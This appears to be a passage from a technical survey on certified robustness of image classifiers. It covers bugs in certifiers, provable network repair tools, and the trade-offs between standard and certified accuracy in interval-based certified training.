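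- **Tied scores.** The program certified any answer for which all the scores were equal, at any distance. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such a tie.
- **Rounding.** With extremely small weights, rounding reduced the computed bounds to zero, so the program certified everything.

Even with these errors fixed, the program could still issue a false certificate. It estimates each operator norm with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so the estimate is too low if the method stops early. The formally verified replacement uses Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above, so stopping early only makes the certificate more conservative. The replacement also computes with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers.

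Ensuring correctness reduced accuracy very little. All distances in this table are Euclidean, and the third column shows how much every pixel can change at once within each distance.

| Dataset | Distance | Brightness levels covered | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Loss compared with the unverified program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.7 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 0.01 points |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 2.3 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 0.03 points |
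| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0.6 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 0.22 points |

Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one. After that, each answer took about 8 milliseconds to certify.

The verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and for now only those without bias terms. This limit matters most on CIFAR-10, where more advanced globally robust networks reach 78.1% certified accuracy at the same distance, though with unverified certifiers. The proof also treats the network itself as computing with exact real numbers. Tobler and colleagues leave its rounding errors for future work.

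### Repairing the network around a failed input

The most direct response to a counterexample is to repair the network so that it gives the right answer on the failed input. Provable repair methods guarantee that it will. This guarantee is more useful if it also covers inputs not used in the repair.

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, repair one linear region at a time with a tool called REASSURE. A linear region is the set of inputs that follow one complete activation pattern, with every neuron fixed. REASSURE works as follows:

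1. Find the linear region that contains the faulty input.
2. Solve a linear program for the smallest linear correction that makes every point in the region meet the specification.
3. Build a small patch network that outputs this correction inside the region and falls quickly to zero outside it.
4. Add the patch's output to that of the original network.

The guarantee covers every unseen input in the repaired region. Fu and Li also prove that, if the patch falls to zero steeply enough, no previously correct linear region becomes incorrect. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network with three inputs, REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions in the area covered by one safety rule, and none of the 79 correct regions they checked became faulty.

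But a linear region and a perturbation ball can cover different inputs. In the small network, the counterexample x = 1.2 lies in the region above x = 1, where both neurons are active. Repairing that whole region so that class A wins certifies x = 0.8 at ε = 0.4, but the network then never predicts class B. An image classifier may have the opposite problem, since the ball around one image can cross a huge number of linear regions and repairing one of them leaves counterexamples in the others.

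The MNIST results show no sign that the repair helps other images. Fu and Li repaired 100 misclassified images from a test set of 10,000, and test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%, so the repaired images account for the entire increase. The repair did no visible harm elsewhere, but *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) reports that REASSURE made robot controllers perform much worse inside the repaired regions. That paper's main repair method avoids this by limiting its guarantee to the samples used in the repair.

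*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents PATCHPRO, a later tool that repairs entire perturbation balls. PATCHPRO starts from a list of inputs with known counterexamples and trains a separate patch for the ball around each one. An incomplete verifier computes how far the patched network is from being provably robust in the ball, and training reduces this number until it reaches zero. If training stalls, the tool splits the ball into smaller boxes and continues. When a new input falls inside one of the repaired balls, the system adds that ball's patch to the original network's scores.

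Repairing the network with PATCHPRO produces a plain robustness proof at the original ε, but the proof applies to the modified network. On MNIST, PATCHPRO repaired every listed input in every test, including 1,000 inputs at ε = 0.3, with no loss of standard accuracy. For one of the networks, those 1,000 repairs took about 16 minutes. An earlier provable method, PRDNN, also repaired all 1,000 inputs but lost 58 percentage points of accuracy, and REASSURE did not finish.

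The system already has the correct label for every listed ball, which makes its perfect score less impressive. In the small network, a patch that adds 1 to class A's score between 0.4 and 1.2 raises the smallest margin in the ball from −0.8 to 0.2, and the proof succeeds. A rule that returned the stored label for any input in a listed ball would give the same guarantee without a patch or a verifier. If an input at 1.15 actually belonged to class B, both the patched network and the rule would label it A with a valid certificate.

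PATCHPRO has no proof for unseen inputs, which matter more. For these, the system applies all the patches trained for inputs of the class that the original network predicts. Chi and colleagues intend this to happen before any attack, so that the patches for a clean image also protect the ball around it. If the system first receives an adversarial version of the image, the network predicts the wrong class and the system applies the wrong patches. A class-pattern check has the same weakness when it relies on the predicted class. Chi and colleagues suggest a separate detector for adversarial inputs, but it would identify the correct class only with high probability.

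Chi and colleagues state that PATCHPRO's repairs also have no provable guarantee for large networks. For these networks, PATCHPRO works from a late layer and estimates the range of that layer's values from a sample of attacks, so some inputs in the ball may produce values outside that range.

Activation patterns can also guide a repair. Gopinath and colleagues' tool NNrepair treats the patterns found by Prophecy as a specification of correct behaviour and uses a constraint solver to find changes that satisfy it. Other recent repairs are aimed at broader improvement and do not certify individual inputs. *DeepProv* (2025) reports that changing a single layer of an MNIST network raised its accuracy under a standard attack from 3.5% to 65.8%, while standard accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Repairs designed for one attack often gave partial protection against others. These gains apply to unseen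 inputs, but only against the attacks tested.

The table compares the proofs that each method provides.

| Method | What it adds | What it proves | Does the network change? | Type of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Random noise and a majority vote | The vote gives the same class within a Euclidean radius | Not necessarily, but the vote replaces its answer | Statistical |
| Neighbour's certificate | Certified radii of nearby inputs | The same, sometimes at a larger radius | As for smoothing | Statistical |
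| Trained reject class | One or more reject outputs | Every input in the ball gets the correct class or a rejection | Yes, through training | Deterministic |
| Globally robust network | Lipschitz bounds on score differences | Every input within a Euclidean distance gets the same class | Yes, through training | Deterministic, except for rounding in the network |
| REASSURE | A patch for each faulty linear region | Every input in the repaired regions meets the specification | Yes | Deterministic |
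| PATCHPRO, without the late-layer shortcut | A patch for each listed ball | Every input in the listed balls gets the correct class | Yes | Deterministic |

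## How much standard accuracy does certified accuracy cost?

Certified training changes a network's weights so that a verifier can prove more of its predictions robust, but the network then usually classifies fewer unperturbed inputs correctly. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy falls by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points at ε = 2/255 and about 35 points at ε = 8/255. On MNIST, it falls by less than one point, even at ε = 0.3. Much of the loss on CIFAR-10 seems to come from making the network easy to verify rather than from making it robust.

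### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the correct class scores poorly against the others. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for two classes and a margin m equals ln(1 + e^(−m)), so it falls as the margin grows.

Robust training aims to lower the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation ball. Computing it exactly is as hard as complete verification, so training methods approximate it. Adversarial training uses L_adv, the loss at the worst point an attack finds, which is never higher than the true worst case. Interval training instead computes the loss from the lower bound on the margin given by interval bound propagation. This loss, L_ver, is never lower than the true worst case.

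For the small network with h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 1) and margin m = h1 − 10·h2, the losses at x = 0.8 and ε = 0.3 are:

| Loss | Margin it uses | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8, at x itself | 0.37 |
| L_adv | 0.1, at x = 1.1 | 0.64 |
| L_ver | −0.5, the interval bound | 0.97 |

Here the attack finds the point with the smallest margin, so L_adv is exact. L_ver is higher only because the intervals are loose. Training can therefore lower L_ver by making the network more robust or by tightening its intervals.

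Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, yet training on tighter linear relaxations produces worse networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work that attributes this to discontinuities that make the tighter losses harder to minimise.

Interval training also needs to start gradually. In the usual schedule, which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos describe in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the network first trains on the ordinary loss for up to a few passes through the data. Then ε rises from zero to its full value, which can take more than half of the training time.

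### Mixing attacks with intervals

Networks trained on L_ver alone are easy to certify but have low standard accuracy. Newer methods therefore give the intervals less influence. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv

In the small example, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.81, and α = 0.002 gives 0.645, almost the same as L_adv.

SABR keeps the interval loss but computes it over a smaller box. It runs an attack, centers a box of radius τ·ε on the point it finds, and shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside the ball. In the example, with τ = 0.5, the box covers the range from 0.8 to 1.1. The interval bound there is 0.8 − 10·0.1 = −0.2, and the loss is 0.80. With τ = 0.1, the range shrinks to 1.04 to 1.1, the bound rises to 0.04, and the loss falls to 0.67.

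Neither loss provides the guarantee that L_ver does, so a verifier still has to check the full ball around each input after training.

Lowering α or τ generally moves a network towards higher standard accuracy. These are some of the CIFAR-10 networks that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos trained for ε = 8/255:

| Method | Setting | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | α = 0.216 | 58.82% | 32.55% |
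| MTL-IBP | α = 0.5 | 55.03% | 34.72% |
| MTL-IBP | α = 0.488 | 51.87% | 35.74% |
| SABR | τ = 0.305 | 59.12% | 28.68% |
| SABR | τ = 0.336 | 58.12% | 31.55% |
| SABR | τ = 0.5 | 54.93% | 34.96% |

The second and third rows have nearly the same α but differ by three points of standard accuracy, because other settings also matter. The third network was trained on a ball 10% larger than the one used for testing, with a longer attack at each step.

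At ε = 2/255, the best values are far smaller, with α between 0.001 and 0.002 and τ between 0.012 and 0.029. Too much weight on the intervals can lower certified accuracy as well as standard accuracy. Melis and colleagues, using a related loss on Tiny ImageNet, reduced α in eight steps from 0.05 to 0.0005. Standard accuracy rose throughout. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the intervals had too little influence.

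### The best trade-offs found so far

Most publications report one network per method, so comparisons depend on the balance between standard and certified accuracy that each method's designers chose. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos instead searched for each method's whole Pareto front. A network is on the front if every other network in the search that beats it on one of these measures is worse on the other.

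Each method got three searches of 100 trials per benchmark. In every trial, an optimiser chose the settings from earlier results, trained a network and measured its certified accuracy with fast incomplete verifiers. The settings included the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the strength of the attack, the ε used in training, and α or τ. The researchers then ran α,β-CROWN on a selection of the best networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Some of the results were:

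| Dataset and ε | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 83.10% | 60.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Plain intervals | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Plain intervals | 62.20% | 28.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Plain intervals | 50.98% | 35.35% |
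| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 42.10% | 27.42% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Plain intervals | 32.12% | 21.60% |

The standard accuracy lost for each extra point of certified accuracy varies along the front, and it is high for the last gains in certified accuracy. At 2/255, moving from the first SABR network to the second lowers standard accuracy by 1.1 points and raises certified accuracy by 4.1. Moving on to the MTL-IBP network lowers standard accuracy by another 2.1 points and raises certified accuracy by only 0.4. At 8/255, moving from SABR to the second plain interval network lowers standard accuracy by 5.1 points and raises certified accuracy by 1.1.

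Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos do not report what ordinary training achieves with the same architecture. The closest figure comes from Melis and colleagues, who trained a network with that architecture to imitate another network's outputs on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, without using attacks or intervals. It reached a standard accuracy of 89.89%.

Poor tuning caused part of the drop in standard accuracy reported in earlier publications. The original SABR results on Tiny ImageNet were 28.85% standard and 20.46% certified accuracy. With better settings, the same method reached 40.61% and 28.86%. Plain interval training also improved when researchers restored the loss term for unperturbed inputs, which others had dropped.

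Better trade-offs may still exist. The search restricted α and τ to between 0.001 and 0.5, and several of the best networks sit at one of these limits. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the ranking by incomplete verifiers had a correlation of only 0.33 with the final ranking among the networks checked, so the search may have discarded good candidates. The narrower CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on has 83.54% standard and 66.04% certified accuracy, which is better than any of the 2/255 networks above.

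### Why tuning on the test set inflates the figures

A test set measures how a network does on new images only if those images played no part in building the network. Researchers in certified training commonly try many settings and keep those that do best on the test set. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos call this practice clearly problematic, but they followed it so that others could compare results.

The figures are too high because the best score among the 300 networks is partly due to luck. With 10,000 test images and a certified accuracy near 64%, the standard error is about half a percentage point. If several networks are equally good, the one with the highest score is probably one that happened to suit these images.

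To measure the effect, the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using a random fifth of the training images as a validation set, and used the test set only at the end. The networks tuned on the test set always had better trade-offs at 2/255, and nearly always did at 8/255. Luck may not explain the whole gap, because the final networks in the second experiment may have trained on only the other four fifths of the images.

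### Differences between training runs

A number called the seed determines a network's random initial weights and the random order in which training processes the data. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. All reached about 99.5% standard accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on each network with the same 100 images and a limit of five minutes per image.

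At ε = 0.007, less than two brightness levels, the verifier certified 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Standard accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. On a second dataset, photographs of the surface of Mars with and without frost, certified accuracy varied by up to 11.8 points.

Le and Cao compare these figures with the gains of 2 to 10 points that 11 papers on certified robustness reported, and conclude that such gains are unconvincing without confidence intervals. But their networks had ordinary training, which doesn't control the margin away from the training images. Certified training does control it, and produces far more consistent networks. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos trained their networks with three seeds each, the standard deviation never exceeded half a point. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust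 Teachers*, De Palma trained six CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with each of two methods, and the 95% confidence intervals for average certified accuracy were at most ±0.25 points. For the other methods, with four networks each, they were at most ±0.70 points. A two-point gain in certified training can therefore be real, but a 0.3-point gain from a single run is very weak evidence of an improvement.

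The variation between MNIST networks is also smaller when measured in ε. Average certified accuracy falls from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, about 30 points for each 0.001. A 29-point gap between two networks therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in the ε they can handle.

Le and Cao also tested whether a seed that gives good results on some images does so on others. They split the 100 images into halves and compared each network's results on the two. For MNIST the correlation was at least 96.6%, so some networks were consistently easier to certify. For the Mars images it fell as low as 31.1%, but with only 50 images in each half, chance could explain much of the drop. A good seed is as useful to an operator as a good method, since the certificates apply to one network. Choosing the seed on validation images would avoid tuning on the test set.

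### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues gave the best-known example of a conflict in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). Here is a version with concrete numbers. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has two kinds of features:

- one strong feature, which equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise
- 10,000 weak features, each a random number with standard deviation 1 and an average of 0.03 for class +1 or −0.03 for class −1

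A single weak feature gives the right class only 51% of the time. But the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for standard accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 cannot affect the strong feature, but can move the average of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features of class +1 then look exactly like those of class −1, and the classifier is right only 0.1% of the time. A robust classifier has to ignore the weak features and use the strong one, which limits its accuracy to 95%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, states the general result that for some distributions, every robust classifier must have a lower standard accuracy.

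This proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they do for photographs. Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that the classes in common image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If every two images of different classes differ by more than 2ε in at least one coordinate, a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest of these images is correct on all of them and robust at ε. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this only requires that at least one of the 3,072 colour values differ by more than 16 brightness levels, which is true of almost any two photographs.

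However, the images in a dataset can be well separated even when standard accuracy and robustness conflict. In the example above, two inputs with 10,000 weak features each will nearly always differ by several units in at least one feature, far more than the 0.12 needed. The conflict remains because a classifier must also handle new inputs. Human vision is a better argument that both are possible for photographs. People still recognise most pictures after every colour value has shifted by eight levels, so the pictures usually contain the information needed for a robust answer.

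Some images are ambiguous even to people, and no classifier can be right about all of them. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, given how much the classes overlap. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) treat robust training as spreading each image's label over its perturbation ball, which blurs the boundary between classes and can increase the overlap. From this, they estimate that no classifier can exceed a certified accuracy of 67.49% on CIFAR-10. They compare this ceiling with SABR's original 62.84% at 2/255.

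The estimated ceiling of 67.49% is probably too low. Tramèr's comparison of detectors includes a CIFAR-10 classifier that withstood attacks on 85% of images at 2/255. If the ceiling were right, those attacks must have missed counterexamples for at least 17% of all images. The ceiling is more likely to be wrong, because Zhang and Sun had to estimate how images are distributed in 3,072 dimensions from a few thousand examples per class, and methods for doing this smooth the data, which itself makes classes overlap. One limit they derive without such an estimate is much weaker. With ten classes, a Bayes error of 5% would cap robust accuracy at 94.4%. Their blurring argument also predicts no loss of accuracy wherever classes really are more than 2ε apart.

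### The price of being easy to verify

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks but are very hard to verify, so they offer a way to separate the accuracy lost to robustness from the accuracy lost to verifiability. De Palma used them as teachers for certified networks, or students. Each student trains on a mixture of attacks and intervals while learning to match the internal values of its teacher, which has the same architecture. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* compares each student with its teacher. The verifier had up to 600 seconds per image and checked only the first 500 test images.

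| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Withstood attacks | Certified, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
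| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | Student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

Every teacher is more accurate than its student and withstands more attacks. The students' advantage is that a verifier can prove their robustness. A conflict between accuracy and robustness cannot explain the students' lower accuracy, because they also withstand fewer attacks.

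If standard accuracy is roughly 89.89% when training without attacks, making networks resistant to attacks lowers it by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and making them verifiable lowers it by about 7 more. At 8/255 the two losses are about 12 and 23 points. The split is uncertain because attacks may miss counterexamples, so the teachers may be less robust than they look. Even so, verifiability seems to account for most of the loss at both distances.

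The small network shows how this can happen. If c is the weight on h2 (10 in the original), then at x = 0.8 and ε = 0.3 the smallest margin is 1.1 − 0.1·c, at the right end of the ball, for the values of c that matter here. The prediction is therefore robust for any c below 11. The interval bound is 0.5 − 0.1·c, which is positive only if c is below 5, so interval training favors c below 5 even though the original network was already robust. Lowering c this far moves the class boundary, c/(c − 1), from 1.11 to beyond 1.25, and the network then misclassifies any true class B inputs in between. The linear relaxation certifies the original network without changing its weights.

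The loss in standard accuracy depends on the training method and the verifier, so better methods can reduce it. Adding a teacher raised De Palma's average standard accuracy at 2/255 from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. Melis and colleagues match the teacher's final outputs instead of its internal values, and their network reached a higher certified accuracy, 65.08%, but a lower standard accuracy, 79.21%.

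On MNIST, certified accuracy comes with almost no loss of standard accuracy. At ε = 0.3, Melis and colleagues' certified network has a standard accuracy of 98.85%, compared with 99.43% for its teacher, and it withstands slightly more attacks than the teacher does.

### Why progress has stalled at 8/255

At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, newer methods have barely improved certified accuracy. Plain interval training, the oldest of the methods discussed here, reaches 35.35%, MTL-IBP reaches 35.74%, and Melis and colleagues' method reaches 35.84%. These differences are no larger than the variation between seeds. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found that all four methods they tested contribute to the combined front at this distance, and that plain interval training does best when standard accuracy matters more.

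A stronger verifier could add at most 0.85 points, because Melis and colleagues' network withstands attacks on only 36.69% of images. The limit is in the network itself. Intervals widen with ε and with each layer, so at 8/255 the network's weights must be tightly constrained for the bounds to stay useful, which leaves less freedom to fit the data. At 2/255, training can give the intervals a tiny weight in the loss and rely on branch and bound for the rest of the verification, but this doesn't produce certifiable networks at 8/255.

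The stall is specific to ReLU networks trained with intervals. SortNet, which Melis and colleagues include in their comparison, reaches 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255. Its neurons compute distances, and its design guarantees that no output changes by more than the largest change to any input coordinate. A prediction is therefore robust whenever its margin exceeds 2ε. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255. But at 2/255 SortNet reaches only 67.72% standard and 56.94% certified accuracy, well below SABR and MTL-IBP on both measures.

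### What patterns cost instead

A pattern-augmented proof does not change the network's weights, so the network keeps its standard accuracy. But inputs that do not follow their class pattern get no useful certificate, or no answer if the system rejects them.

On MNIST, certified training preserves more standard accuracy than class patterns do, and it proves robustness over the entire ball. With class patterns at δ = 0.99, a system that rejects images the patterns don't cover can classify at most 78.2% of test images correctly. Certified training keeps 98.85% standard accuracy and proves 93.98% of test images robust at ε = 0.3. Minimal patterns narrow the gap because they cover 97% to 99% of test images for the three digits that Geng and colleagues tested, but the proof still leaves out part of the ball.

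Certified training loses about 35 points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which leaves more room for an alternative. Patterns could be one, depending on their coverage of CIFAR-10 images, which is unknown. The case for patterns is clearest when the operator cannot retrain the network, because that rules out certified training.
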